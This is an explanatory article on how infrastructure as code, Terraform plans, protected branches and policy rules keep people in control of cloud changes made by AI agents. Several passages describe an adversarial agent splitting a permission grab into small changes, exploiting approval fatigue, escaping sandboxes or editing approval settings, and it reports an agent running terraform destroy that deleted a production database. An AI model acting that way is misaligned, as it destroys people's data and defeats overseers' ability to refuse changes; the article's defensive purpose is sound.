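# Infrastructure as code and change review as ways to keep human authority over operations run by AI

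## What it means to keep authority over infrastructure that AI operates

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks, permissions and other computing resources in versioned text files, which a tool then uses to build them. Change review means holding a proposed change to these files until someone other than its author approves it. Software companies adopted both practices before AI could do this work, largely to stop engineers from breaking things by accident. AI agents (AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps) now write infrastructure changes and sometimes apply them, and some engineers and researchers see the two practices as a way to keep people in charge of what the agents do.

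*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) divides what engineers call operations into provisioning (creating and connecting resources), updates (changing those resources as needs change) and monitoring (tracking whether they are healthy). Engineers and AI agents can both do this work through a cloud provider's web page, typed commands, a program or infrastructure code. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer agents for running and troubleshooting cloud systems, and that these agents act on the same live resources as human staff.

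### How a change reaches production

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to let the web service that shows customers their orders read from the order database. The service needs a network rule that lets its servers reach the database and a permission to read the order tables. The order page would also load if the agent opened the database to every address on the internet or gave the service an administrator's rights, so a test that only loads the page would catch neither problem.

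The quickest method is to give the agent the company's cloud credentials and let it run commands until the page works, but then nobody at the company would see a change before it happened. An engineer writing on the website Infrastructure as Code found that an agent working this way needed several tries to find a working command, wiped out data and configuration, and, when asked for a minor change, replaced a solid implementation with a worse one.

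In the slower method, the agent edits files to describe the new rule and the new permission. Together, the files define the desired state, the set of resources and settings that should exist. According to HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?*, the company's tool, Terraform, then uses a state file, its record of the real resources it manages, to work out a plan, which lists what it would create, change, replace or destroy. The database stays unchanged until Terraform carries out the plan in a separate step, the apply.

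Review happens between plan and apply. The agent submits its edit as a pull request, which is a proposed change to versioned files. Reviewers can comment line by line, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains, and required reviews and automated checks can keep the change from merging into the main version. Human teams already work this way. The handbook page *Review and merge guidelines* from 2i2c, a nonprofit that runs cloud services for researchers, tells engineers to open the pull request without deploying anything, paste the plan into its top comment, repeat this whenever they revise the change, and wait for a colleague to approve.

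After approval, the company can use a staged rollout, releasing the change to a small share of systems and then to more only if nothing goes wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases* uses "canarying" for a partial, time-limited release that engineers evaluate before deciding whether to continue. The shop might give access to one of its twenty web servers and watch it for an hour. If something breaks, a rollback restores the previous version. A protected record, called an audit trail, shows who or what proposed, approved and carried out the change.

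Drift is a difference between the real infrastructure and what the files describe. It arises, for example, when somebody opens the database by hand from the provider's web page. Blast radius is how much harm a change would do if it were wrong. Granting read access to one table has a much smaller blast radius than opening an order database to the internet.

### Four abilities

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The definition suits operations because it allows the shop's staff to be in control of that database while an agent does the work. Applied to infrastructure changes, it suggests that human authority consists of four abilities: to know what will change, to refuse it, to undo it, and to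 establish who is answerable for it. The first three correspond to the loop. They also resemble the powers that the EU's AI Act sets out for human overseers, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises as including interpreting a system's outputs, intervening, reversing and overriding. The fourth is needed because a company is made up of many people, and a decision is hard to correct when no particular person is answerable for it.

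The files and the plan preserve people's ability to know what the AI is changing. In the shop's case, the plan would list a network rule and the range of addresses it admits, so an engineer who can read address ranges would see whether the rule admits twenty servers or the whole internet.

The pull request protects people's ability to refuse a change, as long as the agent cannot approve its own request and has no credentials to apply a change without approval. Policy as code, meaning rules that a program checks against every proposed change, can handle some refusals. For example, the shop could reject any change that opens a database to the internet, whoever wrote it. For human review, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four requirements: the reviewer must have adequate evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene, and a way to change the outcome. Without these,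 approval is largely a formality.

Staged rollout and rollback help preserve the ability to undo a change, but only up to a point. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that rollback may be impossible when an agent takes irreversible actions. At the shop, closing an open network rule might take a minute, but it would not get back customer records that a stranger had already copied. Staged rollout therefore matters here as much as rollback, because it limits the harm that nobody can reverse.

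Audit trails support answerability. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record good enough to reconstruct the events around an operation from beginning to end. Reconstructing events is easier than establishing who is answerable for them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that a human operator acts carefully partly because they may face consequences, whereas the response to an AI system's error happens around the system. A log entry that names only an agent therefore doesn't establish who is answerable, because it omits whoever requested the change, approved it, or gave the agent the power to make it. The name in the log can also mislead, since agents submit some infrastructure changes under a human developer's identity, according to *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as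 Code Like Humans?* (2026).

### The argument for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats delegation as more than handing out tasks. It includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. The case for delegating operations to AI rests on drawing that boundary between proposing and deciding. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure* puts it in two short sentences: "The agent can propose. It should not decide." HashiCorp sells the product that would enforce the boundary, so its confidence deserves some discount, but the reasoning does not depend on the product. Written out, it goes like this:

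1. An agent can change the infrastructure only by changing the versioned files and passing through review.
2. Before a change takes effect, people can learn from the files and the plan what it will do.
3. Someone other than the author can refuse the change, and refusal stops it.
4. The change reaches a few systems first, and people can reverse it while the harm is still small.
5. The audit trail links every change to the people who asked for it and approved it.
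6. People who can know, refuse, undo and assign answerability for changes have authority over them, no matter who or what wrote them.
7. Therefore people can delegate operations to agents without giving up control.

The argument is valid, or nearly so, and it is appealing because reviewers don't have to trust the agent. They also don't have to understand how it arrived at its proposal, because they are reviewing a short text and a list of effects.

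Its opening premise is false if even one forgotten credential lets the agent type commands directly. Having several agents also makes it false, though in a subtler way. Li and colleagues describe one agent that is trying to destroy a virtual machine permanently while another is trying to destroy and recreate it. Whether the machine ends up existing depends on which request arrives first and which agent retries. Even if a person had approved both changes, and each plan was accurate when the reviewer read it, timing would still determine the outcome.

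### The counter-argument

Critics mostly leave the machinery alone and attack the assumption that people will be able to use it.

1. Agents write changes faster than people can read them with understanding.
2. A company that adopted agents for their speed will not let finished changes pile up, so reviewers approve at the pace at which changes arrive.
3. Approval at that pace becomes automatic.
4. Someone who approves automatically neither knows what will change nor makes a decision that could have gone the other way.
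5. The audit trail records an automatic approval in the same form as a considered one.
6. Therefore the record shows consent that nobody gave, and the agents hold the authority in practice while every safeguard appears to be in place.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) state in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. They add that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm oversight long before AI produces work too difficult for experts. The four hundred changes at the shop are too many to review properly, even if each one is simple.

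When reviewers face many requests, familiar features of human attention can lead them to approve automatically. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the resulting condition "oversight saturation" and observes that it can set in well before any failure gets through. A company could therefore go months without an incident and take this as proof that its reviewers are reading what they approve. An approval without a comment doesn't show whether the reviewer studied the plan for an hour or clicked at once.

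The two sides agree on a good deal. HashiCorp itself writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing changes to verifying and approving them. But critics of delegation argue that people will not use the abilities its supporters credit them with. Supporters may answer that authority never required anyone to read everything. A finance director who sets spending rules and reviews only large purchases is still in charge of the budget. Chin and colleagues likewise allow that control can fail at a lower level and survive at a higher one, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* holds that automated checks and bounded permissions can support human governance without manual review of every action.

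This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. Under it, people have authority over the rules that sort the changes, and over an individual change only when the rules send it to a person. Whether that is enough depends on how well the sorting works. The reply also doesn't help a company that still requires a person to approve every change. Reviewers need time to assess the evidence before they can meaningfully refuse a change, so a reviewer with four hundred pull requests and one afternoon doesn't have that ability, even if the access settings allow them to refuse.

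The counter-argument applies less to the ability to undo changes. A program can halt a staged rollout when errors rise, even if nobody has read the change. But the shop's worst case, a database open to the internet, produces no errors, so someone or something has to notice it before it can be undone.

### Changes to the agent's own limits

Discussions of loss of control over AI usually concern something more serious than a badly configured database. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, find that definitions generally refer to people losing the ability to manage, direct or intervene in increasingly capable AI systems. They rank the outcomes by severity and persistence, from "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, to human extinction. The shop's database is at the mild end, but infrastructure also matters to the rest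 of the scale because AI agents themselves run on it.

A company can define an AI agent's permissions, logging and computing resources in the same kind of files that define the web service's database access. Whoever can edit and apply those files can widen the agent's permissions, shorten log retention or start more servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists access and permissions among the features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control. Its example is access to cloud infrastructure, which gives an AI system opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

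Now suppose the agent can change these things only through a pull request that a person must approve. However good it is at writing changes, it can't widen its permissions, reduce logging or add servers unless a person approves. This limit does not depend on the agent's goals.

Human authority depends on change review being the only way to alter the infrastructure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports recent incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and exploited access to sensitive infrastructure. It proposes that assessors check whether agents can obtain credentials, computing power or data beyond what their tasks require. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes the study of cases in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. The approval settings also need protection,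 since an agent that can edit them can remove the approval requirement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that installs a new package or rewrites its own instructions may no longer match the identity and scope that somebody approved. One remedy it discusses is to tie credentials to a fingerprint of the agent's configuration, so that any change cancels them and requires a new authorization.

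### Mistaken agents and adversarial agents

The protection that safeguards give depends on the kind of failure. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, from misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a bias instilled by training. For infrastructure, the practical difference is that a mistaken agent gets the change wrong but leaves the safeguards alone, while an adversarial agent works against its overseers. An agent may be adversarial because it is misaligned or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also allows, because a person designed or instructed it to be.

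At the shop, a mistaken agent opens the database to the internet because that makes the page load. The rule is visible in the plan, and the agent doesn't conceal it in the pull request description. An adversarial agent would avoid such a conspicuous line. It might submit one change that creates an unused role with broad permissions, and another a week later that attaches the web service to that role. If reviewers study only large changes, it would keep its changes small. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

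Partial review therefore works much better against mistakes than against misalignment. Reviewers who carefully read a random tenth of all changes will find roughly a tenth of the mistakes visible in the text, and can learn from them what to forbid by rule. But they may find nothing if a misaligned agent can predict which changes they will read. Shah and colleagues accordingly recommend ordinary safety engineering for mistakes, including testing and staged deployment. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and recommend treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring it closely.

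Ordinary safeguards would still be needed if AI were better aligned, because a well-intentioned agent with an administrator's credentials can still delete the order database by mistake. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions unrelated to misalignment might occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem, and they count such malfunctions among the possible triggers for a loss of control.

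## Writing a change as a declaration and reading its plan

A command changes something, while a declaration describes how it should be. Infrastructure files consist mostly of declarations. At the online shop, the agent might write the new network rule like this in Terraform's language:

```
resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "web_to_orders" {
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.orders_db.id
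  cidr_ipv4         = "10.0.2.0/27"
  from_port         = 5432
  to_port           = 5432
  ip_protocol       = "tcp"
}
```

The text describes a rule that lets a block of 32 addresses on the shop's private network, enough for its twenty web servers, reach the database on port 5432. Terraform works out whether to create the rule, change it or leave it alone, because the text doesn't specify an action.

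Some infrastructure code is harder to read. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) contrasts Terraform with Amazon's Cloud Development Kit, which lets developers define infrastructure in ordinary programming languages, with loops and conditions. Three lines of such code could produce forty network rules, so a reviewer would need a list of the resulting rules even more than the shop's reviewer needs a list of changes.

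### How Terraform turns files into actions

The files call the shop's database "orders", but the cloud provider identifies it by an ID that the provider assigns. The state file links the name to the ID. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes of Terraform used labels on the real resources instead, but some resources can't carry labels. The state file also records which resources depend on which. If the agent removes a server and its network from the files, Terraform needs that record to delete them in the right order, server first.

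To make a plan, Terraform:

1. reads the files to find the desired state;
2. reads the state file to find out which real resources the files refer to;
3. asks the cloud provider for the current settings of those resources;
4. compares these settings with the files;
5. prints the actions that would remove the differences.

HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* explains that during an apply, Terraform locks the state file so that nobody else can run a change at the same time, waits for someone to type "yes", carries out the actions, and writes the results to the state file. If an action fails, Terraform does not reverse the ones it has already completed.

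Terraform may carry out a different plan from the one a reviewer read, because by default it computes a new plan when it applies a change. If an agent pastes a plan into its pull request on Monday morning and a colleague changes the database that evening, the plan may be out of date by Tuesday. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* therefore tells teams to check the final plan again before applying it. Teams can also save a plan to a file and apply that file. Terraform then performs only the actions in the saved plan and doesn't ask for confirmation. However, a saved plan may no longer work by the time it is applied. In one of HashiCorp's exercises, the user saves a plan to upload a file, deletes the storage bucket meant to hold it, and gets an error when applying the plan. This kind of failure is good for human authority, because Terraform stops instead of making changes that nobody approved.

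### Reading the shop's plan

Suppose the agent also adds a line to the database's description, `storage_encrypted = true`, to encrypt the customers' orders on disk. The engineer didn't ask for it, but a reviewer who looks only at the edited files might welcome it as a sensible security improvement. An invented and slightly shortened plan for the whole change could look like this:

```
Terraform will perform the following actions:

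  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ address           = "orders-1.internal" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (38 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

  # aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule.web_to_orders will be created
  + resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "web_to_orders" {
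      + cidr_ipv4   = "10.0.2.0/27"
      + from_port   = 5432
      + to_port     = 5432
      + ip_protocol = "tcp"
    }

  # postgresql_grant.web_reads_orders will be created
  + resource "postgresql_grant" "web_reads_orders" {
      + objects    = ["orders"]
      + privileges = ["SELECT"]
      + role       = "order_page"
    }

Plan: 3 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A plus sign means Terraform will create something, and a tilde marks a setting that will change. The combination `-/+` means Terraform will destroy a resource and then create a replacement.

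The network rule is what the engineer wanted. If the agent had opened the database to the whole internet, the address range would be `0.0.0.0/0`. The permission is also narrow, since `SELECT` allows only reading and the entry names a single table.

The problem is in the database entry. The cloud provider can't encrypt an existing database of this kind in place, so the plan would destroy it and create an empty, encrypted one. The only signs of this are the symbol `-/+`, the comment above the entry and the words "forces replacement". The count in the last line is easy to misread because Terraform counts a replacement as one addition and one destruction, so "0 to change" is correct and the shop's order database is counted under "1 to destroy".

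Real edits behave the same way. In their comparison of cloud interfaces, Yang and colleagues had agents turn a standard virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud into a cheaper "spot" machine. The edit changes one setting, but it requires destroying the machine and creating another. The agent that used Terraform did better than agents using other interfaces, because Terraform handled the teardown and rebuilding. The others had to save an image of the old machine themselves, and failed at that step. Terraform's automation also makes the edit easy for a person to underestimate, and Yang and colleagues warn that users may assume the machine will keep running throughout.

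*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* estimates that about a quarter of agents' pull requests that migrate or remove infrastructure could destroy a resource that holds data. The estimate is rough because it relies on labels from an AI model, and the researchers' main check of those labels contained only three destructive changes. Agents were not obviously worse than people, since the estimated share of potentially destructive changes across all kinds of work was higher for people.

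### Direct commands

If the shop's agent worked with direct commands, an engineer would have no such list to read. A command to encrypt the existing database would fail, and the agent would decide what to do next. It might copy the orders into an encrypted database, give up, or delete the old database to make room for a new one. The engineer could insist on confirming every command, but would then see the steps one at a time, without a computed list of the changes they would produce together.

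In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when they act directly on vague instructions. They built 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. The agents ran in isolated containers without asking for confirmation, and a program compared the system before and after each run.

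Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent touched the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Vague targets caused most of the wrong-object errors. Wording that signalled a large blast radius barely made the agents more hesitant.

The researchers made most of the instructions vague on purpose, so these error rates don't describe everyday work. They also didn't test how many of the errors a preview would have caught. A reader who knew the right target would spot many of the wrong ones in a plan, but a colleague who had seen only the instruction "delete the old one" might have to guess too.

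### Drift and continuous reconciliation

A plan lists every difference between the files and the real infrastructure, so it can include changes that nobody proposed. Suppose an engineer doubles the order database's memory from the provider's web page on a busy evening and forgets to update the files. The next time anyone runs Terraform, perhaps to add an unrelated network rule, the plan will include halving the memory. Terraform prints a notice when it finds resources that were changed outside its control, but the reviewer still has to realise that the old setting in the files is wrong.

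Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, learned from interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers bypass their files to fix outages quickly, to try out performance settings, and to switch on extra logging while they hunt for a fault. These are legitimate reasons, so a company can't get rid of drift just by telling engineers to use the files.

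Terraform also misses some drift. It checks the resources in its state file but doesn't search for others. If somebody created a second network rule by hand that opened the order database to the internet, the plan could still report "No changes." That result means only that the resources Terraform manages match the files.

Terraform compares the files with the actual system when someone runs it, while other tools do so continuously. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, people declare the desired state in text files and a control loop continuously drives the actual system towards it, as *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes. Engineers call the practice GitOps when the files are kept in Git, the usual version-control system, and a program keeps applying whatever the main version contains. GitOps makes unapproved changes less of a threat, because the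 program soon reverses an agent's direct edit to anything the files cover. It can reverse an engineer's emergency fix just as quickly. Under GitOps, merging a change usually also applies it, so people have to read the change before they merge it.

Yang, Guan and colleagues took the opposite approach with NSync, which rewrites the files to match the infrastructure. Cloud providers log every change, whether it comes from Terraform, a typed command or the provider's web page. An AI model sorts the logged calls into categories such as "create" and "update", and simple rules then discard anything that left no lasting difference, such as the creation of a server that somebody later deleted. An agent edits the files, checks which differences remain, reviews its own edits, and stores lessons from successful runs for later runs.

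To test NSync, the researchers created 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, the largest with 1,930 resources. They based most cases on Amazon's own maintenance procedures. A repair counted as correct if Terraform had nothing left to do afterwards except register resources created outside it. NSync produced a correct repair within three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for an agent with the same model but only general-purpose tools. On a single attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. All the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, so agents using current models would probably do better. However, the 97% slightly overstates how useful NSync would be in practice, because a company wouldn't have a known correct answer to check the three attempts against.

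The general-purpose agent relied on Terraform's ordinary plans, which are long and treat the files as correct. It sometimes wrongly concluded that it should deal with drift by applying the old files, which would have erased the change it was supposed to record.

For human authority, NSync's accuracy matters less than its assumption that people want to keep all drift. If an intruder had changed the order database's existing network rule to admit the whole internet, NSync would write that change into the files, making it part of the desired state. Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted drift to future work. Until someone solves that problem, a reviewer should treat a reconciling pull request as a request to approve a change that has already been made.

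An agent that looks for drift also depends on its tools. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some diagnostic tools were rigged to return nothing. A standard agent then solved 27.3% of its tasks, while a pair of agents that had to check each property with two different tools before drawing a conclusion solved 50.0%. The tasks involved diagnosing faults in a running cloud application, and the agents used a fairly modest open model, so the exact figures are weak evidence about Terraform. The problem still applies there, since an empty answer can mean that a resource is missing or that the tool is broken.

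### What a plan leaves out

Even an up-to-date plan can leave out details. The infrastructure consultancy Cloud Posse points out that Terraform always asks for approval before making changes but doesn't always show exactly what they will be. For example, the provider assigns a new server's address only once the server exists, so until then the plan lists the address as "known after apply". This is usually harmless, but it matters more when a network rule admits traffic from the new server's address, because the reviewer then approves the rule without seeing which address it admits.

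Terraform also hides values that engineers have marked as secret. In HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, changing a secret key forces Terraform to replace a resource. A reviewer can see in the plan that Terraform will destroy the resource, but the new key appears only as "(sensitive value)".

A plan also doesn't show the code inside shared modules, which are bundles of infrastructure code that many projects reuse. An agent's edit might only raise a module's version number from 4 to 5. The plan lists the resources that the new version would create or change, but the code that produced them may sit in a repository that the reviewer has never opened. A module can also contain a script that runs during the apply, and Terraform can't predict what the script will do.

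The plan doesn't show the data inside a resource. The entry for the order database would look the same whether the database held three test orders or every order since the shop opened. The plan also covers only one set of files. Li and colleagues note that tools like Terraform can't detect changes that other teams or agents are making at the same time through their own workflows.

Finally, a plan can be wrong because the state file is wrong. Companies with very large infrastructures sometimes set Terraform to skip querying every resource, which is slow, and use the values it stored earlier. HashiCorp warns that this can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan. If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to create all of the infrastructure, even if it already exists.

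### The DataTalks.Club incident

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted DataTalks.Club's course platform while helping Alexey Grigorev move a different website to Amazon's cloud. Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev had decided to add the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which would save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. At about ten o'clock he let the agent run the plan and then the apply. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

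Grigorev noticed that Terraform was creating a long list of resources, even though the infrastructure already existed. When he asked why, the agent explained that Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure. He cancelled the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those.

While the agent was working, Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This sounded logical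 to him, so he let it go ahead, and the command ran with automatic approval.

It deleted the private network, the load balancers, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automated snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups disappeared with the database.

Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon happened to have a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account, and its staff restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The table of students' answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. The section "Releasing a change in stages and undoing it" covers what a company can do when no such copy exists.

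Afterwards, Grigorev moved the state file to shared online storage, switched on deletion protection both in Terraform and at Amazon, and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. A program now restores a copy of the database every night and checks that the copy works. His agents no longer run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and carries out destructive actions himself.

Reading the destroy plan before approving it would have stopped the deletion. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, the destroy command uses the state file to decide which real resources to delete, and it asks for confirmation unless someone has turned off the prompt. The older state file described the production platform correctly, so the plan would have listed the production database. Grigorev relied on the agent's explanation of what the command would do, when Terraform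 could have shown him a list that didn't depend on the agent's understanding. He writes that letting the agent run the plan, apply and destroy commands removed the last safety layer.

He might still have missed it. Terraform had built the duplicates from the same files as the originals, so they would have had the same names in a plan. A tired person who expected to see duplicates would have had to notice the length of the list or check the identifiers. Keeping the state file in shared storage from the start would have been the more dependable safeguard, because Terraform would never have created the duplicates.

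Grigorev made the mistakes and describes them frankly. *Incident 1424* in the AI Incident Database records the same events, but it adds little independent confirmation because its two listed reports are Grigorev's post and a news article about the case.

Failing to set up shared storage for the state file, which started the trouble, is common. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* looked for six wasteful or fragile patterns in 2,645 matched pairs of pull requests, and this one was the most frequent. Agents introduced it in 7.7% of their pull requests and people in 7.6%. Agents seem to have picked up the habit from human code, and it becomes more dangerous when an agent can also apply the change.

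### Whether declarations will last

Kief Morris writes on the website Infrastructure as Code that his agent behaved badly when it had direct access to his cloud account. He thinks agents make infrastructure code more valuable. When the agent worked through code, it started from what already existed and improved it in small steps. Morris could check the code before deploying it, test it on a disposable copy and rebuild the system if something broke. He also hopes that agents will adapt ready-made components to each company's needs, which might finally make infrastructure code easy to share. His evidence comes from one personal project, and he says code alone isn't enough to make agents reliable.

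Arnaud Lheureux and David Wright, who give their own views in Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026), accept that infrastructure code is the authoritative record today but expect this to change. They predict that agents will read a company's security policies and architecture diagrams and then call the cloud provider's interfaces directly. These documents would become the authoritative record of what people want, and a trace of the agent's intent, plan, calls and checks would show what it did. Infrastructure code would be one of several formats an agent could generate along the way. People would still approve high-risk actions.

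The experimental evidence doesn't settle the matter. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the agents that typed commands and the agent that used Terraform all succeeded at every task that involved creating virtual machines. On changes to existing machines, the Terraform agent succeeded only 33% of the time, against 67% for each of the others, although it did best on the change that required rebuilding a machine. The researchers suspect that the state file was too long for the model to take in. They tested only a few tasks, using models from the GPT-4 generation, and today's models can take in far more text. They concluded that agents should combine interfaces. This would help the agents but also cause more drift.

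People's authority depends not only on how well agents perform with each interface but also on what people can learn before a change happens and where that information comes from. Terraform computes its plan from the files, the state file and the provider's responses, so a reviewer can use it to catch an agent that has misunderstood its own change or is lying about it. If the agent writes both the plan and the trace, the reviewer has to trust the agent's account. The diagrams that Lheureux and Wright have in mind are also much less exact than code, so two agents could build different networks from the same diagram.

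Lheureux and Wright keep some checks outside the agent. The cloud provider would reject any resource that broke the company's rules, whoever requested it. But this wouldn't stop the shop's agent from replacing the database unless someone had thought to write a rule against it.

Li and colleagues propose a third arrangement, in which it matters less whether agents use files or direct calls. Their system, CloudWeaver, sits between all the interfaces and the cloud provider. It keeps a shared map of resources and operations in progress, and checks each call against the map before passing it on. For example, one agent could not delete a network while another was creating a server in it. This would help with conflicts that a single Terraform plan can't show. However, CloudWeaver checks whether operations are compatible, so it might let an agent delete the order database if no other operation conflicted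 with the deletion.

People could still refuse a change if infrastructure files were no longer used. Some cloud providers already offer their own previews, which Lheureux and Wright mention under names such as "what-if" and "change sets". A program outside the agent's control would have to preview the effects of the agent's calls in this way and hold the calls until a person decided whether to allow them.

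## Setting who may approve and apply a change

People can refuse a change only if the change waits for their answer. In many teams it waits out of habit, because engineers know they should ask a colleague first. An agent told to fix the order page may not share that habit, so the shop needs settings that make unapproved changes fail. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, includes a control that uses software to "prohibit changes to the system until designated approvals are received". The quotation comes from *Configuration Management (CM)*, which reproduces the control's text and is published by FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

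### The parts of a binding approval

The shop keeps its files in Git, where a branch is a named line of versions. The main branch holds the desired state, and an automated series of programs, called a pipeline, tests and applies whatever reaches that branch. When the shop protects the main branch, its Git hosting service rejects any update that lacks the required approvals and checks. Without protection, an agent with write access could push an edit straight to the main branch, and the pipeline would apply it within minutes. The agent could also rewrite the branch's history to hide the edit. SLSA's *Source*, part of a voluntary industry standard for producing software securely, lists blocking such rewriting among its requirements. Protection should apply to administrators too, because otherwise an agent running under an administrator's account could bypass it.

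An approval is worth little if the approver doesn't understand the file. Hosting services therefore let a company name owners for sensitive files and block any edit to those files until an owner approves it. The shop's database engineers might own the database files, and its security staff the permission files. Without named owners, the agent could get a permission change approved by any colleague with approval rights, perhaps a web designer who checks only that the order page works. Long lists of owners weaken the safeguard, since GitHub requires approval from only one of them.

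GitHub also stops the author of a pull request from approving it, so an agent can't open a request and approve it from the same account. But an agent that can use two accounts can open the request with one and approve it with the other. The agent should therefore have no access to any account that can approve requests.

Planning and applying need different permissions, because Terraform only has to read the infrastructure to compute a plan but has to change it to apply one. If the pipeline uses one identity (an account with its own permissions) for both, the agent may be able to change things during planning. An infrastructure file can make Terraform run an outside program to look up a value, so the agent could put a harmful command there, and it would run with full permissions before anyone had seen the plan. With a separate, read-only identity for planning, the command could not change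 anything. It could still read the state file, which often contains passwords, so the planning identity also needs tight limits.

Credentials that stay valid for years end up in logs, settings files and old laptops, where an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find them. An agent with the apply credential could skip the pull request and run commands directly. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk. The pipeline proves to the cloud provider which repository and branch it is running for, and receives a credential that expires after, say, an hour. The provider can issue the apply credential only for the protected branch. An agent could still delete a database within that hour, so the pipeline also has to prevent the agent from accessing the credential.

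Approval should apply to one exact plan. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a narrow network rule, widen the rule to the whole internet, and merge the new version under the old approval. SLSA prevents this for the code by requiring reviewers to approve the final revision. It also ties each approval to a context, such as one branch of one repository, so moving reviewed content elsewhere requires another review. The infrastructure plan can still go out of date after reviewers approve the final code, so the shop can have the pipeline save the plan and compute its fingerprint, a short string that changes if anything in the plan changes. The pipeline then applies the plan only if its fingerprint matches the one the reviewer approved. The agent must not be able to write to the place that stores the approved fingerprint.

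Finally, the shop needs emergency access. At two in the morning, the engineer who has to repair the database may be the only person awake, with nobody to approve the change. If there is no official way around the gate, engineers will keep a permanent administrator's password for such nights, and an agent on an engineer's computer could use it at any time. NIST's catalogue, as reproduced in FedRAMP's *Access Control*, includes an "audited override" that defined roles can use under defined conditions. At the shop, an engineer could request administrator's rights for an hour, and the request would alert colleagues. The engineer would then update the files so that the repair doesn't turn into drift. Agents shouldn't be able to make this request, because an agent waiting for approval to finish its task might mistake the delay for an emergency.

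### A rule against destroying databases

Policy as code adds refusals that don't depend on a reviewer's attention. Here is a short rule in Rego, the language of a free tool called Open Policy Agent:

```
package main

deny contains message if {
  some resource in input.resource_changes
  resource.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in resource.change.actions
  message := sprintf("This plan would destroy %s", [resource.address])
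}
```

Terraform can export a plan in a machine-readable format. The rule checks the exported plan for Amazon databases of one type and, if the plan would delete any of them, returns a refusal, which stops the pipeline.

A replacement includes a deletion, so the rule would have caught the agent's unrequested encryption setting even if the reviewer had missed it. The rule works equally well no matter how many plans it checks in a day.

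However, the rule covers only the cases its author thought of. Amazon's clustered databases have a different type name, `aws_rds_cluster`, so a plan to destroy one would pass. So would a plan that leaves the database in place and runs a script to empty its tables. The shop can write more rules as it discovers gaps.

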